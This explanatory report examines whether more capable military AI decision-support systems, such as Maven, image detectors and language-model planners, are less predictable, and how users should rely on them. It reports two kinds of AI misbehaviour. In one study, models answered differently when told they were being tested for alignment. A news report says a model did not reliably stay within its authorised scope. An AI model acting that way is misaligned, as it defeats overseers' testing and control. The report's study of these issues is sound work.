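# Capability and Trustworthiness in Military AI Decision Support

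## What do these systems do, and what do capability and trustworthiness mean?

A military decision-support system is software that informs or recommends a decision that a human then makes. Armed forces use such systems to spot vehicles in satellite images, warn of attacks, match weapons to targets, schedule aircraft and draft plans. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways name three typical outputs: an analysis of intelligence, a recommended target and a ranked list of courses of action. A course of action (COA) is a plan that a staff proposes to its commander, such as crossing a river tonight at the northern bridge.

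In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) sort the tasks that governments and vendors have proposed into three categories: awareness (where are the enemy's units?), planning and execution (which battery should fire?), and prediction (will this plan work?). They are most wary of prediction. Software can work out where a ballistic missile will land because its flight follows known physical laws and radars can measure it. Uprisings are harder to predict because they depend on people's intentions, which nobody can measure directly, and there are at most a few hundred historical examples.

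### One strike, from image to order

Suppose a US Army corps is hunting for an enemy missile launcher. Without modern software, people do nearly all the work by hand. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes a 2024 study on this older process, in which soldiers collect and process data, seek permission, match munitions and pass the permission on, and errors can occur at every step. Software can now be used at five points before the commander approves.

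The first step is detection. A satellite takes an image with an ordinary camera or radar, and a computer-vision program marks whatever resembles the objects in its training examples, usually with a label and a confidence score. At the XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters for rapid deployment, the programs search for objects including missile launchers, towed guns, radars and ships. *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* reports that the detections then appear as a live map layer that the whole staff can see.

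A mark on one image is weak evidence, so the system combines it with drone video, infrared, intercepted signals, and the known positions of friendly units. The staff want to know whether the mark and a radio signal from the same valley come from one launcher or two, and whether the object is hostile.

Next the staff nominate the launcher as a target and give it a priority. In air operations this step takes about 24 hours of a 72-hour planning cycle, and planners have mostly done it in spreadsheets and slides (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). One command may move a site to the no-strike list while another still works from an old copy of the target list. A single shared database would prevent that mistake without advanced AI, and much of what these systems offer is similarly simple.

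The next step is to choose a munition, which depends on the target and the effect the commander wants. Closing a building for a week, for example, takes a different munition from destroying what is inside it. Some systems already recommend which munition to use on a target. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that AI tools can do this reliably for air missions and would leave it to experienced planners. They are much more confident that AI tools can do the job that follows, allotting aircraft, crews and tankers across hundreds of missions, because delivery companies solve a similar scheduling problem every day.

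If the launcher is part of a larger problem, the commander will want several plans to choose from. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that drafts several courses of action for a staff to compare.

Finally, a person approves the strike, and the software sends the target data and the fire order to the artillery's own control system. The approval is a real decision, but software has already helped determine which objects the commander sees, in what order, and which weapon is paired with each. For example, if the detector missed a launcher, it is never presented for approval.

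### Fixed rules, trained classifiers and language models

Three quite different kinds of software can do this work, and the word "AI" covers all of them.

In a rule-based system, engineers specify what the software should do, such as label an object a missile if it flies above a certain speed, at a certain height and heading. The Patriot and Aegis air defence systems, which the US military deployed in the 1980s, contained rule-based "expert systems". Operators could also set them to engage incoming missiles automatically, which goes beyond decision support. When such a system makes a mistake, an engineer can trace the rule responsible. However, the rules can still be wrong or be applied to situations their writers never imagined.

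Engineers train a classifier on many labelled examples instead of writing its rules. An algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its labels mostly match those in the examples. The image detectors in the strike above are trained classifiers. Their task is narrow, so testers can compare each answer with the truth and count the mistakes. They are also *opaque*, meaning users can see the input and the output but cannot follow how one produced the other. An analyst can see the picture and the label "launcher", but she cannot interpret the millions of multiplications that connect them.

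A large language model learns from enormous amounts of text to continue a passage, and will respond to almost any request in ordinary language. It is also opaque, and its task has no clear limits. Probasco and colleagues describe early product demonstrations of an all-purpose "battle buddy" that identified enemy units, analysed intelligence, drafted courses of action and sent commands to an uncrewed vehicle. They worry that no one can test a system for everything a user might ask of it, and that a conversational manner encourages users to ask for more than anyone has tested. They do not object to language models as such. These models also present falsehoods as fact, which researchers call hallucination.

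One product may contain all three kinds, so whether it is reliable depends on which kind is being assessed.

### Maven Smart System

The running example is Maven Smart System, the best-known American decision-support system. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to apply machine learning to drone video. Google, the first partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a US data-software company, then built the present platform. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026), based on Palantir's public demonstrations, reports that Maven draws on more than 150 data sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar and signals intelligence. On screen, yellow outlines mark potential targets and blue ones mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. A recommender proposes weapons and munitions for each target.

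The XVIII Airborne Corps first tried Maven in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that by 2022 the corps needed 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. This often-quoted ratio measures labour. It does not show how many of the targets were correct, so Maven's accuracy and its part in the 2026 war with Iran need separate evidence.

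Maven's spread is easier to document. By early 2026, all the US combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations across the world, had licences. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes the defence official James Mazol, who said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 on 22 September. A licence of 1 October then opened Maven to the whole Marine Corps, including the reserves. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) adds that about 5,500 Marines had used it in a single month before an August training summit.

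NATO acquired a version in 2025. Defence24's *Polish Armed Forces and artificial intelligence. MoD signs an agreement with Palantir* lists Ukraine's forces among the users. TechRadar's *Palantir signs another major government defense deal* reports that Poland signed a five-year contract in late 2026, worth about $300 million, that covers all its service branches.

These totals are weak evidence about strikes, because many of the 100,000 may never nominate a target. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, also cites logistics, force readiness and budgeting among Maven's uses (ExecutiveGov, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026).

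### Capability and the three senses of predictability

*Capability* is how well a system performs its task on average in a test. If an imaginary launcher detector labels 940 of 1,000 test images correctly, its capability on that test is 94 per cent.

*Predictability* is how well users can foresee when the system will be right, and when and how it will fail. People use the word in at least three senses, and a system can be predictable in one sense but not the others.

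The weakest is a known error rate. Testers have found that the detector errs on 6 per cent of images, so a commander can expect about 60 mistakes in the next 1,000 but does not know which images they will affect. Probasco and colleagues compare this to tossing a coin many times. You can be nearly certain that about half the tosses will land heads, but you can't predict the next one.

A more useful kind of foresight applies to individual cases. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 test images show snow on the ground, and that 50 of the 60 errors are in those images. The detector is then wrong half the time in snow and about 1 per cent of the time elsewhere (10 errors in 900 images). An operator who knows this can tell that an error is more likely before she reads the label, and can send the snowy images to an analyst. If the 60 errors were spread at random, the overall error rate would be the same,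 but she could not tell which images to send.

A confidence score is supposed to provide this foresight automatically. It works only if the system has good *calibration*, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the objects it marks as launchers with 80 per cent confidence, about 80 per cent should be launchers. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call the scores of present classifiers "often dubious", since a classifier can attach high confidence to a wrong label. They add that operators generally lack tools to warn them when an output is more likely to be wrong.

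The remaining sense is repeatability, meaning that the same question gets the same answer. Fixed rules normally have this property, and so does a classifier once its engineers stop training it. A language model usually picks each word partly by chance, so two officers who type the same request may get different plans. Repeatability makes a system easier to test and audit, but it does not guarantee that the system is accurate or that its users can understand it. A repeatable detector that mistakes a certain fuel truck for a launcher will do so every time, and the crew may not know why.

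A known error rate can also stop being accurate because of *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions in which engineers trained or tested a system and those in which soldiers use it. Probasco and colleagues give the example of software that finds flooded buildings from above. A model trained on images of Houston would not necessarily do well in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. If the imaginary detector were used in a winter campaign in which half of all images show snow, its overall error rate would rise from 6 per cent to about 26, even though the detector itself had not changed. An operator who knew how snow affects the detector could predict this increase, but not from the 6 per cent figure alone.

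### Trustworthiness, trust and reliance

*Trustworthiness* is the set of properties that justify relying on a system, such as reliability, predictability and honest confidence. A fuel forecasting system is trustworthy if its forecasts are close to actual use in repeated exercises and it flags the days when its data are stale. Capability contributes to trustworthiness but is not enough on its own. The wording of a system's output also matters. Probasco and colleagues contrast the output "there is a 90% chance of an uprising" with a statement that unrest followed in 90 per cent of the past cases in which certain indicators appeared. Both give the same number, but the second lets a reader ask how many cases there were and whether this one resembles them.

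*Trust* is a person's attitude towards a system, such as an officer's confidence in a forecast. *Reliance* is acting on the system's output, with or without trust. An officer with two minutes to decide and no other source may rely on a detector she distrusts, and another may trust a detector that his orders forbid him to use. Surveys of how soldiers feel about a system are therefore weak evidence of how they will use it.

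Users' trust in a system and its trustworthiness do not always match because they have different causes. Trustworthiness depends on how the system performs over many cases in the conditions where it is being used, and few individual users see that record. They base their trust on what they see, such as a polished screen, a fluent explanation, a colleague's story, or one memorable mistake.

So people can trust a system more than it deserves. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt, as when an analyst sees a row of bus windows but still accepts the label "launcher". Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a version that affects whole staffs, in which people check less because they assume the system has already cross-checked everything.

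People can also trust a system too little. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject advice from a machine that one would accept from a human. For example, a planner might reject the software's supply route but accept the identical route from a colleague. Outdated impressions have a similar effect. An officer who judged Maven by its disappointing 2020 test would have known little about the software the corps was using two years later.

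A force should want calibration in its users as well as in the system, meaning that users rely on the system as much as its real reliability warrants. An operator using the imaginary detector would act on its labels over bare ground and check them in snow. The operator and the detector then form a *human-machine team*, a group of people and systems judged by their joint result. A detector that misses camouflaged launchers can do well when paired with an analyst who finds them, while an excellent detector and an excellent analyst may not do well together if both miss the same targets.

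### The choice at issue

A second detector for the corps might make 30 errors in 1,000 images, compared with 60 for the older one, but in no pattern that anyone has found. The errors would occur in both clear weather and snow, often with high confidence, and an operator looking at a wrong label would have no reason to doubt it. With the older detector, the staff know where to look for most of the errors.

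The new detector does much better on the test. Whether it leads to better strikes depends on what the staff can do with 100 images that they know to doubt, and on how closely the test resembles the war. The corps faces this dilemma only if more capable systems fail in ways that are harder to foresee.

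## Are more capable systems less predictable?

People who expect more capable systems to be less predictable usually point to a supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, which is how well a person can follow a model's steps from input to output. A short list of rules is easy to follow but captures only simple patterns, while a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers can capture much subtler ones but is opaque. In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, illustrated the idea with a chart showing learning methods becoming harder to explain as they became more accurate.

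### Simple models on structured data

Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that DARPA's chart had no data behind it and no units on its axes. She calls the trade-off a myth, above all for structured data, which are tables whose columns are already meaningful, such as a truck's age, mileage and last service date. She argues that a short list of rules often does about as well on such tables as the most complex methods.

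One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, and its formula is a trade secret. A program called CORELS searched data from Broward County, Florida, for the best short rule list and found three rules that need only age, sex and the number of past offences. The two had similar error rates, so COMPAS's extra factors and secrecy did not make it more accurate. But experts designed COMPAS by hand from surveys, so the comparison does not show whether three rules could match a modern neural network.

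Rudin's work on electrical failures in New York City is closer to a military maintenance problem. The records were messy, and some dated from the 1890s. With the data held fixed, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent. The team made larger gains by reading the models, noticing errors and false assumptions in the data, and correcting them. Her theory is that good simple models exist because many models usually fit a limited set of data about equally well, and the more of them there are, the more likely it is that at least one is simple.

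Later comparisons mostly support her view for tabular data. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability on such data. However, *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison by Johansson and colleagues in which opaque methods were more accurate, by a limited margin, on 16 classification tasks from drug research. Finding the right simple model also takes work. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. No method was consistently best at classification, and the best method for a dataset could not be predicted from the dataset's measurable properties.

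The newest opaque models may have weakened Rudin's case even for data in tables. CatBoost is a popular method that combines many decision trees, too many for anyone to follow. In *TabArena* (2025), a public comparison, switching from a tuned CatBoost ensemble to the best method for each dataset would have cut error by about 8 per cent on average. In the TabArena leaderboard that *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces, the figure is about 21 per cent, and a new network called Kumo-Tabular wins 95 per cent of its match-ups. These figures compare opaque methods with each other, so they do not measure how much accuracy is lost by choosing an interpretable one.

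*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) measures more directly how much accuracy a network loses when it is made interpretable. It changes the network's last stage so that each prediction is a weighted average of known cases, and a user can see which cases counted and how much. On 55 datasets, the modified network's accuracy stayed within 0.12 percentage points of the opaque version's. The part of the network that determines which cases are similar is still opaque.

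Rudin suggests that anyone who introduces an opaque model should have to report how well interpretable models do on the same task. This requirement would make sense for a fuel forecast or a maintenance schedule, where the comparison is easy to make and the interpretable model may well perform better.

### Images, language and plans

Satellite images are different because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Nobody can write a useful short rule about pixels, so a model has to learn the features that matter, such as a launch rail, from training. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains here. She offers a compromise, the prototype network, which compares parts of a new image with parts of training images and adds up the similarities to label the whole image. One such network identifies a sparrow by matching its head, throat and feathers to earlier examples. These networks have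 been about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were built from. A launcher detector of this kind could show an analyst that the cab in a new image resembles a cab in a training image, although the network's measure of resemblance is itself learned and hard to inspect.

Rudin's objection has much less force for language and planning. The models in her examples choose between a few labels or estimate a risk, whereas a staff may want a system that reads 200 reports and drafts a plan. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* replies to her that models that are interpretable by design can't handle many real problems. It cites an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. A commander could make the same argument, but an army at the start of a war usually can't measure average outcomes as a hospital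 can, on cases much like the next one.

Interpretability also differs from predictability. Anyone can work out that the three-rule list will predict an arrest for a 19-year-old man, but not whether the police will arrest him. A judge who reads the rules can see that they leave out how serious the present charge is, and so knows when to doubt the prediction. COMPAS leaves this out too, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know that it does.

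### The detector that was 90 per cent confident

Opaque image classifiers can fail badly without any outward sign, as a US Air Force experiment showed in 2021. The original report, Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, gives 90 per cent as the system's own estimate of its success rate and about 25 per cent as the actual rate, though the two figures are easy to mistake for a test score and a battlefield score.

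Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. The program first searched for a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with a slanted view. It then searched for several missiles in data from a different sensor, which looked from almost directly overhead. It was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the second task, although its own confidence in its answers was 90 per cent. Military Times later wrote that the program scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", but Simpson was describing a test.

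An operator who trusted that confidence would have expected about 10 wrong labels in every 100, but about 75 would have been wrong. A rule that sent only low-confidence labels to an analyst would probably have missed most of the errors. The report gives no sample size, and the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so it is unclear which change caused the errors.

Simpson blamed the training data. As the researcher and former Navy pilot Missy Cummings explains in the same report, a program becomes brittle when too many of its examples come from one sensor or viewpoint. Makers of self-driving cars can film more pedestrians, but an air force has few pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles and can't simply take more from other angles.

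The experiment involved only one program, so it cannot show that a stronger one would have been harder to predict. It does show that neither high confidence nor good performance in familiar conditions is evidence of how a program will perform in unfamiliar ones. An engineer who knew that the training images were taken at an oblique angle could have expected trouble with overhead images without understanding any of the network's calculations.

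### Do stronger language models fail more erratically?

Language models allow a more direct test, because researchers can give weak and strong ones the same problems. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios built from real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries, places and weapons removed. Each model drafted a course of action for every scenario. Three were closed commercial models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro), three were large models that anyone can download, and three were small enough to run on a gaming laptop, which stood in for field hardware.

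Each plan received a decision-quality score between 0 and 1, based on ten points. Choosing the right targets and allocating forces were worth up to three points each, and timing and protecting friendly troops were worth up to two each. A separate legal score measured how often the recommendations complied with the laws of war. In more than half the scenarios, one side was over three times as strong as the other.

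| Models | Decision quality, forces up to 2:1 | Decision quality, forces over 3:1 | Share of quality lost | Legal compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed commercial | 0.89–0.95 | 0.69–0.76 | 20–22% | 85–92% |
| Large open | 0.83–0.88 | 0.51–0.60 | 32–39% | 76–82% |
| Small, for field hardware | 0.36–0.41 | 0.09–0.13 | 68–75% | 31–39% |

The strongest models' performance varied least between easy and hard scenarios, the opposite of what would happen if capability made models erratic. An officer who had tested a small model only on evenly matched battles would have badly overestimated how well it would perform in a lopsided one.

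The scoring has a problem because the three judges, the language models GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also being tested. They used checklists written by experts, and on a sample of 27 scenarios their legal verdicts matched those of human experts 85 to 93 per cent of the time. Some favouritism is still possible, but it is unlikely to explain the gap between the top and bottom rows, since Gemini, which was not a judge, also scored more than five times as high as the best small model when forces were lopsided.

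The models also differ in the kinds of errors they make, which the averages don't show, and this difference gives the premise some support. The small models frequently authorised strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning their protected status. Even a tired officer would catch that at a glance. The closed models' violations were mostly borderline, such as misjudging whether the expected civilian harm was proportionate to the military gain. A plan with that flaw looks much like a sound one. Li and colleagues did not test whether officers can spot either kind of error, so the difference in how easy they are to spot is an inference from the outputs.

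The strong models also gave little warning when their information was poor. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.84 on complete scenarios, 0.74 with 40 per cent of the sentences removed, and 0.52 with 60 per cent removed. Replacing 40 per cent of the facts with conflicting reports did more harm, lowering its score to 0.48. Models tended to follow one account and ignore the other instead of reporting that the sources disagreed, as a careful staff officer would have done. A commander can therefore expect contradictory intelligence to spoil the advice, but she has to notice the contradiction herself.

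A score also applies only to the exact version of the model that was tested. Engineers often compress models to run on small hardware, such as a computer in a vehicle, by storing their internal numbers less precisely. When Li and colleagues compressed Llama-3.2-3B from 16 bits per number to 4, its legal compliance fell from 31 per cent to 7.5 per cent.

### The same crisis, run again

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) offers some evidence on whether a model gives the same answer twice, which WARBENCH did not measure. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises of 14 turns each. GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 each chose the actions in 30 runs, divided equally between three regions of the world. The available actions included strikes on military targets, dual-use targets such as power plants, and plainly civilian targets such as hospitals.

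LLaMA-3.1 struck a civilian target at least once in about two-thirds of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini-2.5 in about a sixth. Region made no significant difference, so the choice of model mattered most. But the same model behaved differently from run to run in near-identical crises. GPT-4o hit civilian targets in roughly ten runs and none in the other twenty. A prediction that Gemini-2.5 would strike no civilian targets would have been right in about five runs out of six, so here the model with the fewest violations was also the easiest to predict.

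The models' behaviour also changed within runs. Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target an approximate number of expected civilian casualties. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a short trial would have made the models look more restrained than they were in a long crisis.

The experiment was small, and all three models are now old. The average number of civilian strikes per run differed significantly only between Gemini-2.5 (0.90) and LLaMA-3.1 (3.47). Half of the 30 available actions were attacks, which may have encouraged aggression, and Drinkall did not otherwise vary the prompts.

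Rivera et al. (2024), Lamparth et al. (2024) and Shrivastava et al. (2024) also tested language models in simulated crises. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) cites them as evidence of escalation, differences between models and inconsistent responses. Chupilkin's own experiment, on 20 newer models, shows that a small change can alter a model's answer.

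Each model played a national leader and rated its willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The scenario described five factors, each set to high or low: the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Every model rated all 32 combinations ten times. Chupilkin then repeated the experiment with one sentence added at the start: "You are tested for alignment with human values". *Alignment* here means acting in accordance with human goals and values.

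With the sentence added, average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell for all 20 models. The probability of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 models without the sentence, while civilian victims had the largest effect for 12 models with it. The change was mainly because models gave less weight to success and domestic support. The evidence that they gave more weight to civilian victims was mixed.

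Armed forces test systems before they field them, but a test prompt that resembles an exam may produce behaviour that does not recur in the field. In Chupilkin's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered zero almost every time when the prompt included the added sentence, with an average of 0.06. Without the sentence, it averaged 26.8. Its answers to the first prompt were extremely repeatable, but testers who used only that prompt would not have discovered the difference, however many times they ran it. Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone, and his scenarios are far simpler than a real crisis. He also did not rank the models by capability, so it remains unclear whether stronger ones are more sensitive to such cues.

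### Half the time, or four times in five

A model appears less capable when it is required to be more reliable. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model can complete with a given chance of success. Task length is the number of hours a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more for a 50% chance of success and about 3 hours for an 80% chance.

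Few commanders would accept one failure in five without a check. METR fits a smooth curve to its results, and a curve of the same kind through these two points would reach 95 per cent success at tasks of about half an hour and 99 per cent at about four minutes. These values are rough extrapolations that METR did not measure, but they suggest that the tasks a system can complete with near certainty are much shorter than the headline figure.

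METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Most of those tasks are software work, so the hours do not convert directly into hours of targeting or planning. The 16-hour limit matters for predictability because horizons have lengthened from one generation of models to the next. A stronger model fails less often on a task of fixed length, but its error rate on the longest tasks it can attempt is poorly known because current tests cannot measure it reliably. If a staff gives a better model harder work, failures may also be as frequent as before.

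Error rates also don't measure whether a system will do only what its user has authorised. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its flagship model. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Days earlier OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models, and the Associated Press reported that it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards.

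In the Astra case, a developer built a stronger model and then judged it too unreliable to release, but this does not show that the added capability caused the problem. The risk also depends on what actions the software can take. A planning assistant that can search databases and send commands could exceed its authority, while a detector that only labels images has no way to do so.

### Which kind of predictability suffers

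Users' ability to predict how a system will handle individual cases is the kind of predictability that greater capability is most likely to reduce. Better training tends to remove the crude errors that users have learned to expect, and the remaining errors look more like correct answers. The borderline legal errors in WARBENCH fit this pattern, although none of these studies measured whether users could foresee a model's mistakes. The loss is not inevitable. A stronger detector may still make most of its errors in a recognizable condition such as snow, and well-calibrated confidence scores would show an analyst which outputs to check.

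Greater capability does not make a system's error rate harder to predict in the same way. The rate usually falls as models improve, and how well anyone knows it depends on the test. For example, the Air Force program met conditions that its training had not covered, and Claude Mythos Preview reached the limits of METR's tasks. Repeatability depends mostly on how engineers build and run the system, so a small language model's answers can vary just as a large one's do.

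A model is not more predictable just because it is weaker. A force that replaced a strong language model with a small one would get more errors and, judging by WARBENCH, larger differences in performance between easy and hard scenarios. It could predict that most plans for a lopsided battle would be bad, but it would have no good plans to use instead. To make the system predictable in a useful way, the force would have to change something other than the model's capability, for example by narrowing the task, using fixed rules, or choosing a detector whose failures testers have already mapped.

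## When does a less accurate system lead to better decisions?

A less accurate system can lead to better decisions if its users can tell which of its answers to check. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) built a small mathematical model of this idea in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* In their model, a person receives a recommendation with a confidence score, and either accepts it or ignores it and solves the case alone.

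### When to accept and when to check

Suppose an analyst must decide whether an object is a launcher. She gains 1 point for a correct decision and loses β points for a wrong one, where β is at least 1. If she solves the case herself, she is right with probability a, and she loses λ points for the time and effort whether or not she is right.

| | Decision correct | Decision wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the advice | 1 | −β |
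| Solve alone | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

Let p be the system's confidence, and suppose it is honest, so that p is the true probability that the recommendation is correct. Accepting is then worth, on average,

p − (1 − p)β = (1 + β)p − β.

Solving alone is worth

a − (1 − a)β − λ = (1 + β)a − β − λ.

She should accept when the value of accepting is at least as large as the value of solving alone. The −β appears in both and cancels, and dividing by 1 + β leaves the rule

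p ≥ a − λ/(1 + β).

The right-hand side is the threshold that the system's confidence has to exceed. It is lower than a because checking takes effort, so an analyst should accept advice that is slightly less reliable than her own judgement. As the penalty for an error grows, λ/(1 + β) shrinks and the threshold rises towards a. For example, with a = 0.90 and λ = 0.2, the threshold is 0.80 when the penalty is 1 point, 0.86 when it is 4 and 0.89 when it is 19.

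The system's accuracy therefore matters only when its confidence is high enough for the analyst to accept its recommendation. In other cases, she ignores the recommendation and checks for herself. A developer can improve her decisions by making the system more accurate on the cases she will accept, even if that makes it less accurate on the cases she will check.

### Two imaginary systems

In this invented example, the staff are right 90 per cent of the time on their own (a = 0.90), checking a case deducts 0.2 points (λ = 0.2) and an error deducts 4 (β = 4), so the bar is 0.86.

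System H is right 92 per cent of the time, but it attaches the same 92 per cent confidence to every answer. System P is less accurate but more predictable. It is right 85 per cent of the time, and it flags its weak cases, which make up a fifth of the total. It is right on 33 per cent of the flagged cases and 98 per cent of the rest.

The staff accept everything from H because 0.92 is above the bar, so each case with H is worth 0.92 − 0.08 × 4 = 0.60 points. With P, they accept the unflagged answers, each worth 0.98 − 0.02 × 4 = 0.90, and solve the flagged cases themselves, each worth 0.90 − 0.10 × 4 − 0.2 = 0.30. The average with P is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.78 points per case.

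| | System H | System P |
|---|---|---|
| System's answers correct | 92% | 85% |
| Cases the staff check | none | one in five |
| Final decisions correct | 92% | 96.4% |
| Average points per case | 0.60 | 0.78 |

P's poor performance on flagged cases does no harm because nobody uses its answers to them. If its developer raised its accuracy on those cases from 33 to 60 per cent, P would score over 90 per cent on a standard test, but the staff would make the same decisions.

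P's lead depends on the staff being good at the flagged cases. In the model, they are equally accurate on every case, but snow or camouflage that confuses a detector may also confuse an analyst. If the staff's accuracy on flagged cases falls to 80 per cent, P's average drops to 0.68. At 72 per cent the two systems tie at 0.60, and below that H does better. At the tie, P's users still decide correctly slightly more often than H's (92.8 per cent of the time), but the effort of checking cancels out the gain.

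The same payoffs can be used to compare the imaginary corps's two launcher detectors. The older one made 60 errors in 1,000 images, 50 of them in the 100 snowy images, and the newer one made 30 errors in no known pattern. If analysts check every snowy image, the older detector yields 0.88 points per image and the newer one 0.85. The older detector is better only if the analysts read at least 84 per cent of the snowy images correctly. The corps would have to test its analysts on those images to find out, because a test of the detectors alone would not measure the analysts' accuracy.

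### Training a system for the team's score

Bansal and colleagues also tried to build such systems by training classifiers to maximise the team's expected payoff. Standard training instead tries to make a classifier confident in the right answer on every case. They compared the two methods on two artificial datasets and four real ones, of which two covered credit, one covered whether convicts reoffend and one covered deaths in hospital. They trained a linear model and a small neural network on each dataset, making 12 comparisons. They assumed that a person who checks is always right and set penalties of 0.5 for checking and 1 for an error, so the bar was 0.75.

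Expected payoff rose in 10 of the 12 comparisons, while the system's own accuracy fell in 11 of them, by 0.1 to 24.7 percentage points. These results seem to confirm that a less accurate system can lead to better decisions.

However, the realised payoff, calculated from which decisions turned out right or wrong, fell in 9 of the 12 comparisons, including all 8 on real data. For the linear model on the hospital data, expected payoff rose from 0.694 to 0.760 while realised payoff fell from 0.800 to 0.765.

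The two measures can diverge because expected payoff depends on the system's stated confidence. With these costs, a correct recommendation that the user accepts adds 0.60 to expected payoff if the system is 80 per cent confident and 0.98 if it is 99 per cent confident, although the decision is the same and earns 1 point in both cases. Training can therefore raise expected payoff partly by making a system more confident, which does not improve any decisions.

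Bansal and colleagues checked whether their training method had failed to find the best models. They reduced each real dataset to two features and searched the possible linear models exhaustively, but the mismatch remained. When they searched directly for the highest realised payoff, they found models that beat the standard ones on four of the six datasets. The gains on real data were tiny, at most 0.007. The largest gain was on an artificial dataset they had designed to illustrate the idea. So the experiments support the model's logic but give little evidence that this kind of training improves decisions on real problems.

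They also found cases where people would do better without the model's advice. On one credit dataset, the standard linear model was 73 per cent accurate, but its expected team payoff was 0.487, slightly below the 0.5 that a person would earn by ignoring it. The retrained version had low confidence in every prediction, so the human decided every case.

On most of the datasets, the gain in expected payoff shrank as the penalty for errors rose. A user who is always right sets a higher bar for advice as the penalty rises and accepts less of it, so the system matters less. In the invented example, the gain grows because the staff are fallible and P's unflagged answers are more reliable than H's. If the penalty for an error is 9 points instead of 4, P earns 0.60 points per case and H earns 0.20. The model takes β as given, but choosing the right value for a mistaken strike is a moral and political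 judgement.

### Confidence that separates right from wrong

The rule requires confidence scores that match how often the system is right, a property that Li and Steyvers call calibration in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*. For P to beat H, the scores must also have what they call *discrimination*, or metacognitive sensitivity. Discrimination is how reliably a system gives higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones. System H is perfectly calibrated, since it is always 92 per cent confident and is right 92 per cent of the time. But it has no discrimination, so its scores don't help anyone decide which answers to check.

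A common measure of discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. This is 0.5 if the scores contain no information and 1 if they perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones. Engineers can often correct poor calibration after training by rescaling the scores, but they usually have to change the model itself to improve its discrimination.

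Li and Steyvers calculated how accurate a human and an AI would be together if the final answer always came from whichever was more likely to be right. The AI's accuracy matters most when the human is weak. As the human gets better, the AI's discrimination matters more, and a less accurate AI with better discrimination can produce the better joint result. This agrees with the invented example, where H gives better results once the staff are bad enough at the flagged cases. They tested the theory by pairing 20 versions of image classifiers with labels from human volunteers, and it closely predicted the joint accuracy. A statistical rule made the final choice in these pairings, so they do not show what people would do with the same scores.

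*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested this on people. The experimenters divided 110 participants between five AI advisers of differing accuracy and discrimination. The three most relevant groups were:

| AI's accuracy | AI's discrimination | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

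People did 11 points better with the 55 per cent adviser than with the 66 per cent adviser whose confidence was uninformative. They could accept the 55 per cent adviser's answers when it was confident and rely on themselves for the rest. This is direct evidence that a less accurate system can lead to better human decisions. But each group had only 21 to 23 people, and the 55 per cent adviser's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones almost perfectly, with a discrimination of 0.99. Military classifiers' confidence scores are often dubious and may discriminate much less well.

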